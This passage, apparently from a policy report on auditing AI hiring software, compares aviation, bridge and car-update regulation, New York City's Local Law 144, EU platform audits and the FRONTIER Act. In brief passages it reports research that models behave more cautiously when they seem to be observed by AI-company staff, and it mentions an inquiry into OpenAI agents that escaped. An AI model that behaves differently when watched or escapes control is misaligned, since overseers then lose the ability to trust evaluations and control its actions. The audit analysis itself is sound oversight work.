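| The product and 55 employers | $320,000 | The auditor may find them, and sees how they appear in use | The auditor finds about three |
| The product and all 400 employers | $1.7 million | The same | The auditor may find all 20 |

The middle plan fits within the $400,000 a year that the employers could pay into a common fund, even after adding $64,000 for a second firm to repeat a fifth of the work. It is also the best value, provided that when the auditor first finds a problem, it checks for the same problem at other employers. If the auditor finds that one hospital's cut-off excludes part-time nurses, the vendor can take minutes to list every employer with a similar setting, much as federal officials searched Mississippi's bridge data for critical ratings. The auditor then examines those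 employers too.

Such a search finds only faults that are visible in the settings. If recruiters at one firm never read past the first page of the list, the vendor's database won't show it. Where such a fault would do serious harm, the employers need separate audits, and someone has to pay the $1.7 million they would cost.

### How aviation decides which changes matter

In the United States, the rule on changed products (14 CFR 21.101) determines which safety requirements a modified aircraft must meet. Normally the maker must show that the change, and every area it affects, complies with the rules in force when the maker applies for approval. The maker may use older rules if the FAA finds the change is not significant. It may also use them for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newest rule would add little safety or be impractical.

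A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with relevant earlier ones. A related rule requires a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft.

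The rule is sensible because makers would leave old aircraft unimproved if every improvement meant recertifying the whole aircraft. But it also gives them a reason to keep extending old designs. The 737 MAX kept an older system of cockpit alerts because the FAA accepted that meeting the current requirement would be impractical. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process handled individual changes well but did not adequately address their combined effects. The reviewers wanted authorities to assess each change as part of the whole aircraft, and to have criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements.

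The FAA still approves new versions of the 737 by amending the old certificate. It did so for the MAX 7, and the Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's trade group, welcomed the decision as the result of "years of rigorous technical review" (*AIA Statement on FAA Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 7*).

Small changes can add up even faster in software. Suppose that women's selection rate at one of the ranker's employers starts at 90% of men's, and that each monthly release lowers this ratio by 1%. No single release looks significant, but after a year the ratio is below the four-fifths guideline:

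0.90 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.798

The vendor should therefore compare each release with the last one that an auditor examined, instead of with the previous month's.

### How car regulators handle software updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates to vehicles and is closer to the ranker's situation. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must work out which vehicles it will reach, whether it is compatible with them, and whether it affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the maker must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Other updates can go out without a fresh approval.

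The regulation also provides for approved software to have an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. An update that changes the approval also changes the number, so the inspector can tell whether the authority knows about the car's software. For updates sent over the air, the maker must ensure that a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state.

This system can keep up with monthly releases because the authority examines the maker's procedure once and then sees only the updates that matter. Its weakness is that the maker decides which ones matter. An authority can't rely on those decisions unless it has examined the procedure closely, and the Dutch regulator was reluctant to do that with Tesla's.

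European law on AI is less clear. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider described at the first assessment. But Davis and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how much a company can change someone else's AI before taking on legal duties of its own. A hospital that rewrites the ranker's criteria may not know whether it has become responsible for the result.

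The vendor may not control every change either. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. If the ranker relied on another company's model, the vendor might have to replace that model suddenly, and the last audit would no longer describe the product in use.

### Triggers for auditing the ranker again

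Auditors of the ranker could combine the two approaches. Once a year they would audit the vendor's procedure for releasing updates, and between audits certain events would trigger new tests. The first three triggers below adapt existing rules for aircraft and cars. The last three, including their numerical limits, are the author's suggestions.

| Trigger | What the auditor does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
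| The vendor replaces the scoring model, or its supplier does | Audits the whole product before release | Aviation rule: principles of construction |
| An assumption in the last audit fails, for example because employers start rejecting applicants automatically | Audits everything that relied on the assumption | Aviation rule: certification assumptions |
| A release alters something that an audited requirement covers, such as how the parser reads career breaks | Repeats the tests for that requirement | Regulation 156: effect on an approval |
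| Scores for more than 2% of a fixed set of 5,000 test résumés move by over one point since the last audited release | Audits the whole product | Author's suggestion |
| New settings at an employer would have changed the outcome for more than 5% of last year's applicants | Audits that employer | Author's suggestion |
| Twelve months pass without any other trigger | Audits the product and a new sample of employers | Author's suggestion, after the fixed intervals for bridges |

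The auditor should keep the 5,000 test résumés secret, since a vendor that had them could adjust each release to keep their scores unchanged. The auditor's computer can run them through a new release overnight, so the check adds little to the cost of the monthly cycle. The check would miss a change that affects only an unusual kind of résumé, which is one reason for the yearly audit.

### Too few auditors

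Stein and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how many auditors advanced AI would need, in the first half of 2024. They began with the staff that other regulators employ for each billion dollars of industry revenue. By their count, about 1,820 FAA employees did comparable work for an industry with revenue of some $63 billion, or 28.9 people per billion. Applied to an American AI industry that they put at $25 billion, this gives about 720 people:

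28.9 × 25 ≈ 720

The ratio for medical devices gives about 160, hence their forecast of hundreds of public employees.

Stein and colleagues also estimated the work needed to test one model, or one major update to it. They expected that in one to three years, each of four kinds of test, such as attacks by experts and studies of the model's effects on society, would need 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-months for all four. They call their figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's size may not determine how many audits it needs. The AI industry has also grown since 2024, which by their method would raise the industry-wide total.

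Demand for audits is already hard to meet. In October Johnson reported that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. A Massachusetts bill, described in Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026), would require yearly compliance audits of AI companies and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If each evaluation took 40 to 400 person-months, three a year would keep 10 to 100 people busy full time on a single model. Irwin found that too few people have the right skills. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told her that continuing audits were "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a federal bill under which the government would do some of the checking while private auditors build up their numbers.

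Audit teams need broad as well as deep skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo adds that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, and that they need access to people above all.

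Established regulators have trouble recruiting too. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in the 2025 financial year and lost 424. The jobs require so much experience that the average recruit to its safety organisation is 46, and the agency offers some inspectors $25,000 to work in places where posts are hard to fill.

Most of these warnings concern the developers of the most capable AI. Auditors with the skills to audit the ranker are easier to find. If the invented price of $4,000 pays for 40 hours of work, auditing a sample of 55 employers takes 2,200 hours, a little more than one person works in a year. Auditing such samples for a thousand vendors of similar products would take about 1,200 people, somewhat fewer than the number who inspect American bridges.

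### Sending auditors where the risk is highest

A regulator can cover more deployments with the same number of auditors by sorting the deployments into risk tiers and examining the riskiest more often. Bridge owners similarly shorten or lengthen inspection intervals based on risk.

Deciding what counts as risky is difficult. Bridges on urban Interstate highways are 6% of American bridges and carry 37% of the traffic, according to the Congressional Research Service, but only 3% of them are in poor condition. Of rural bridges on local roads, 10% are in poor condition. Inspectors who focused mainly on the busiest bridges would protect the most drivers but miss most of those in poor condition.

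The ranker's auditor faces the same choice. Suppose the auditor examines the 40 largest employers and spends the remaining 15 audits on a random sample of the other 360. If all 20 misconfigured deployments belong to smaller employers, the chance of finding even one falls from 95% to 58%. The lower chance may be acceptable if the 40 largest receive most of the applications. But a tier system should always keep some random audits in its lowest tier, because otherwise nobody will discover that the sorting was wrong, as it was for the legs of the Fern Hollow bridge.

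### Watching the ranker continuously

Under continuous monitoring, each employer would send the auditor monthly counts of how many men and women applied and how many of each got through. This would cover every deployment and every release at little cost, using data from real applicants. The FAA's 300 directives a year are good evidence that many problems are found only after approval, although some directives deal with ageing parts, which software doesn't have.

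Monthly figures are noisy, however. With 400 employers and twelve months, the auditor makes 4,800 comparisons a year. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting bias, a perfectly fair ranker would set off 240 false alarms:

400 × 12 × 0.05 = 240

If the auditor acts only when the same employer raises an alarm two months in a row, the number drops to about 11, assuming the months are independent. But the auditor then notices real faults later, and may miss them entirely at an employer with 20 applicants a month.

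Experts disagree about how much live monitoring can reveal. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Research published in August by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, supports him. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. They found small average differences in behaviour, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when users seemed to work at AI companies. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts the value of having people review random samples of use, because this doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

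For the ranker, both are right. Monthly counts would reveal a bad release that had passed its tests, but only after employers had used it to reject people, so the auditor still has to test each important change before release.

### Using AI to audit AI

An AI system could read all 400 employers' settings and records and flag the suspicious ones for human auditors to examine. Suppose it flags 18 of the 20 misconfigured deployments and wrongly flags 19 of the 380 sound ones. The auditors would then examine 37 employers and find 18 misconfigured deployments, whereas they would find about three by examining a random sample of 55. These detection rates are invented, and the advantage over random sampling depends on them.

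Auditors can't easily check such rates through their ordinary work. In this example, 363 employers have no flag, and two of them are misconfigured. If the auditor spends the 18 audits left over from the original 55 on a random sample of those 363, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two.

Planted faults give a better measure. The auditor could prepare 100 deliberately misconfigured copies and see how many the AI system flags. If it flags 90, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The system may do much worse on faults that nobody thought to plant. Goyal and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested lie detectors on unfamiliar lies.

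Investigators already use AI to read long records, as they did in the inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents. But an AI auditor may share weaknesses with the system it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model. If that model has learned to treat part-time work as a sign of low commitment, it could give a nurse a low score when ranking and then accept that score when auditing. The client should choose an auditing model from a different supplier, though this is only a partial remedy because separately built programs can still fail on the same cases.

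For now, AI is most useful to auditors for sorting and searching, where a person can confirm each fault it reports. Auditors need to be more cautious when it reports no faults. A regulator could refuse to count an employer as audited based on an AI system's findings alone until the system's makers had published how many deliberately planted faults it missed.

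## Reporting the result and making it count

In July 2020 Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the lawyer Megan Cacace completed an 89-page civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned. They found that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump represented "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. As the German Marshall Fund points out, no agreed standard defined what counted as failure, and nobody could force Facebook to change anything.

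An audit of the invented résumé ranker could end the same way. To prevent that, the auditor has to write a report precise enough to act on, and someone needs the authority to act on it.

### What the report should contain

Suppose the auditor has finished testing the ranker at the hospital that hires nurses. The report needs eight entries:

| Part of the report | Entry for the hospital | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
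|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The December 2026 release, with the hospital's current settings | The verdict covers later releases and other employers |
| Standard | Requirement A: among qualified applicants, each sex's rate of getting through is at least 80% of the other's | The auditor judged whether the ranker is "fair" in every sense |
| Access | The vendor gave a test copy and the parser's output, and refused to show the training data | The auditor examined the training data and found nothing wrong |
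| Tests | The auditor ran the résumés of 100 women and 100 men from the hospital's own records | The auditor relied on the vendor's figures |
| Uncertainty | The ratio was 0.74; for future applicants it could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84 | The next 200 applicants will fare the same |
| Verdict | Fail, on past results | A list of concerns amounts to a pass |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the vendor or hospital makes an important change | An old verdict still holds |
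| Disagreements | The vendor wants the hospital to lower its cut-off; the auditor wants the vendor to repair the parser | Everyone accepts the proposed remedy |

A certificate often gives little more than the verdict and a date. The ranker passed requirement B, which concerns career breaks, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as "independently audited for bias". A hospital that saw only those words would not learn that the ranker had failed requirement A at another hospital, or that two requirements existed.

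The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable AI models, would require most of these entries. Each assessment report would have to describe its scope, period, methods and materials, and any limits on what the assessor could examine. A named person would certify that the report left out nothing important. The public version would have to describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

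Under the bill, a favourable finding has no fixed expiry date, but an assessor who decides that it is no longer valid must report this within seven days. The bill also exposes disagreements by giving the developer fourteen days to say what it will do about each report, and the assessor a further seven days to say whether that is enough.

### Closure, recall and grounding

Regulators of bridges, cars and aircraft can respond to a bad finding in several ways, and some of their measures let people keep using the thing while someone repairs it:

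| Measure | Who has to act | Can people keep using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight limit on a bridge | The state or the owner posts it; drivers have to obey it | Yes, with lighter vehicles |
| Closure of a bridge | The state or the owner | No |
| Recall of a car (US) | The maker repairs it free of charge | Usually, even if the owner ignores the recall |
| Airworthiness directive | The aircraft's operator | Only if the operator meets the directive's terms |
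| Grounding of an aircraft type | Every operator | No |

A recall is the weakest of these, because the maker must offer a repair but the owner can decline it. An airworthiness directive binds the operator, who cannot legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Grounding is the most expensive. US airlines could not fly passengers on the 737 MAX for 20 months, which gave Boeing a strong reason to satisfy the FAA.

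A regulator could use all of these measures for the ranker. It could limit the hospital's use by requiring a recruiter to read every résumé that the ranker would reject. It could order the vendor to repair the parser in every copy, which would be easier than a car recall because the vendor already sends out a new version each month. It could give each employer 30 days to install the repair. If the fault were serious enough, the regulator could make all 400 employers stop using the ranker until they had installed it.

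Repairing the software would not help people it had already rejected, so the regulator should also make employers run recent applications through the corrected version. The hospital would then find the 30 women and five men whose part-time work the parser had dropped, and could invite them to apply again.

Officials need the power to order these steps, and it helps if the rules sometimes require them to use it. A state must close a bridge that can't carry 3 tons. At Fern Hollow, inspectors put their warnings about the rust in a category that didn't require the city to act, and the city ignored them.

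### Finding out when the standard is wrong

An auditor who checks a system against a standard may never discover that the standard is inadequate, but accident investigators can. In 1983 a section of the Mianus River bridge in Connecticut fell and killed three people, although inspectors had examined the bridge the year before. After that failure, Congress added special procedures for critical steel parts in 1987. Reviewers of the 737 MAX questioned the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, which Boeing and the FAA had both accepted.

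This work needs people outside the regulator, because the regulator may have written the bad rule or approved the bad design. The NTSB can criticise the FAA because it is a separate agency. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it publishes them, and an agency that rejects one has to explain why.

Aviation agencies also collect reports of near misses so that they can learn about hazards before accidents happen. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, in exchange for information it would otherwise never receive.

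Hiring software needs such a system more than aviation does, because wrongful rejections are much harder to notice than crashes. A recruiter at one hospital might see that the ranker gave an experienced nurse a strangely low score and think nothing of it. A central office that received the same report from ten hospitals could ask the vendor to check the parser.

Most recent American laws on AI incidents would not help, because they deal with catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A ranker could wrongly reject thousands of nurses without causing a reportable incident. The EU's AI Act goes further, because its definition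 of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination in hiring.

### What New York City requires

New York City passed the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it is the best test of whether requiring them works. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

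The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law took effect in January 2023, but the city didn't begin enforcing it until 5 July, after two rounds of comments on the detailed rule, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* and the rule's history.

The rule narrows the audit duty to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same ranker, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rule covers its tool.

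The auditor must have had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's own example combines data from several employers. Of 1,390 men, 667 got through, or 48.0%. Of 1,181 women, 555 did, or 47.0%:

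0.470/0.480 ≈ 0.98

A tool that gives scores, like the invented ranker, requires a different calculation. The auditor finds the median score of all the applicants and compares how many people in each group scored above it. This can hide the harm, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and five are women, the ratio among those it interviews is:

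0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33

The auditor could report perfect equality at an employer that interviewed three men for every woman.

Missing data can also mislead. In the city's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants got through, and their impact ratio is 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race nobody had recorded, and the auditor leaves them out. If just 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall just below the four-fifths guideline:

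(170/412)/(412/797) ≈ 0.798

The rule does require the auditor to state how many people the calculation omits, so a careful reader could at least spot the problem.

Employers that use the same tool may share an audit, as long as they give the auditor any data they have from using it. This saves money, but the average for all 400 employers could hide the hospital's bad result. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with this law and may keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

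### What New York City got

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). *Null Compliance* (2024), which reports the results, does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and some may have carried out an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An investigator can't distinguish these cases from outside, a condition the paper calls "null compliance".

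The employers had good reason not to publish audits. By the paper's calculation, the highest possible fine for a year of violations is $547,500, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would give the plaintiff evidence. So the low count probably reflects both the narrow definition and a sensible fear of being sued, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

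Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. This gap shows how little the public can learn from the audits. It doesn't show that 96% of the companies were evading the law, since much of this software may fall outside it.

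The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier result. One report disappeared from the web before the researchers could verify their copy of its data, so they excluded it. If the city kept every audit, it could compare a tool's results from year to year, as an engineer can compare successive reports on a bridge.

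The earlier study cited by Gerchick and colleagues counted 386 published impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. These may look better than the unpublished results, because employers with bad results had the most reason not to publish. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing demographic data, they found that many tools could fall below the guideline.

### How the city enforced the law

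In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its information line to make test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

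The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence, the data and the methods. No court has ruled on these, but a few borderline cases would not explain the gap. The department had seldom consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise.

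The 32 companies had all published audits, and the department found them on lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. So it checked employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that published nothing faced little scrutiny. A bridge authority would make the same mistake if it inspected only bridges whose owners had sent in reports.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 cases fully. These refusals matter more than the recommendations it accepted, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

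The department may have changed since. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale describes a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Researchers still can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect. The most useful fix would be to require every employer that uses automated screening to submit either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. The city would then have something like the national bridge inventory, and could check a random sample of the statements.

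### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses two of New York's weaknesses. The European Commission names the companies that need an audit, so a company can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and companies must publish the reports. Article 37 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an annual independent audit of how it meets its duties, such as handling complaints about removed posts and assessing the risks its service creates.

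The platform chooses its auditor, within legal limits. The auditor can't sell the platform other services connected with the audit in the year before or the year after it, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall verdict negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall verdict as one that fails twenty, and readers have to check the individual conclusions to tell them apart. Unless the verdict is positive without comments, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead.

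Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that established audit firms would dominate this work and reduce it to standard procedures, and that tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors would weaken it. The first reports, published in late 2024, partly support their warning. The accounting firm EY audited Google and Meta, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. But X hired the consultancy FTI, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist.

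The vagueness of some duties may matter more than the choice of audit firm. Platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Terzis and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how platforms should study their algorithms. An auditor can confirm that a platform held meetings about election risks and wrote a document. But the auditor has to choose a threshold for deciding whether the platform was diligent, because legislators didn't provide one.

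The regulator brought about the clearest change at a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier and published its preliminary findings before X's first audit became public, so it didn't need the audit to find these breaches. Audits may still help the Commission choose future cases and may lead platforms to correct smaller failings, but those corrections are hard to separate from the ones the threat of a fine would have produced anyway.

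The Act also lets approved researchers request data from the platforms, which gives the public a way to check the auditors. New York has no such check.

### What AI laws require now

Most new laws on the most capable AI models require companies to publish their safety plans, and few require anyone independent to check them. None of the American laws below covers the invented ranker's vendor, which is far too small:

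| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly the largest developers of advanced AI | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
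| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of advanced AI | Publish and update a safety framework; report on new models | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of hiring software, among others | Manage risks, keep records and assess conformity before sale | Only for some kinds of system |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | At least every year |

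*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach. AI companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. That is reasonable while nobody knows which precautions work best. But checking those claims takes skilled staff, and Singer and colleagues concede that California must strengthen its capacity for independent assessment.

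Illinois goes further by also regulating the auditor's access and how results are kept and published, as the Transparency Coalition explains. But its audits will mostly check a company against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass, much as Google passed the privacy assessment that measured it against its own goals. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors.

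Of the rules in the table, only the European ones cover the invented ranker. The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so the vendor itself must assess the software before sale and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. This process will resemble American self-certification of cars more than European type approval. For some other systems, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, the maker may need an outside assessor called a notified body. The hiring rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

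### The federal bill that OpenAI backed

On 15 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement to let a third party assess its work.

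The bill has two levels of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a federally licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, which the Illinois audits largely don't do. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read the official version and then quietly ask for changes.

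The standard is less impressive because the assessor must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could also justify a lot of risk.

The bill does allow something like grounding an aircraft. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can restrict or suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger. The government would therefore have to keep justifying the order, whereas the FAA could keep the 737 MAX grounded until it was satisfied with the repairs.

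The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed it soon, the Illinois audits might never begin. New York City's hiring law would probably stay in force, because the bill preserves rules on how people use AI.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

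### Should passing an audit protect a company from lawsuits?

New York's experience is the best argument for giving audited companies some protection from liability. An employer that finds and publishes a bias gives rejected applicants evidence to use in court, which it could have avoided by never looking. If a good audit reduced a company's liability, companies would want audits, and a city wouldn't need to search for companies that avoid them. It also seems fair to treat a vendor that met a demanding public standard better than one that ignored it. American law already protects the makers of some medical devices in this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's most rigorous form of approval generally bars patients from suing the maker under state law over the device's safety.

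The first argument against legal protection is that a pass may prove little. The ranker passed requirement B, but that is no reason to stop nurses from suing over how it treats part-time work. Protection would also make a lenient auditor more valuable, because a company would be buying immunity as well as a certificate. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings for clients who stood to gain much less. Congress took this side for cars, providing by law that meeting a federal safety standard doesn't exempt a maker from liability. The 737 MAX had a type certificate, and if that had protected Boeing, the families of the 346 people who died could have lost their claims for compensation.

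Broad protection is harder to justify while companies choose their own auditors, but narrower protection could ease the problem in New York. If an employer published a bad result promptly and fixed the fault by a deadline, the city could waive its fine, and courts could refuse to treat the publication as proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Rejected applicants could still claim compensation. Aviation's reporting system similarly waives penalties without taking away anyone's right to sue. California's SB 813 is vaguer and only lets a court take an audit into account.

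Auditors want protection as well. The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed assessor immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, few firms might take the work, because one claim could bankrupt them. TÜV SÜD, a large firm, faces claims of about €600 million over the Brumadinho dam.

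This immunity goes too far, because it would protect an assessor that was merely careless. The bill relies instead on the licence, which the government would have to revoke if a model the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives assessors a good reason to report their doubts only if officials are willing to close down one of the few firms able to do the work. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would keep firms in business and still make them pay for careless work. It would also give insurers a reason to find out which assessors were careless.
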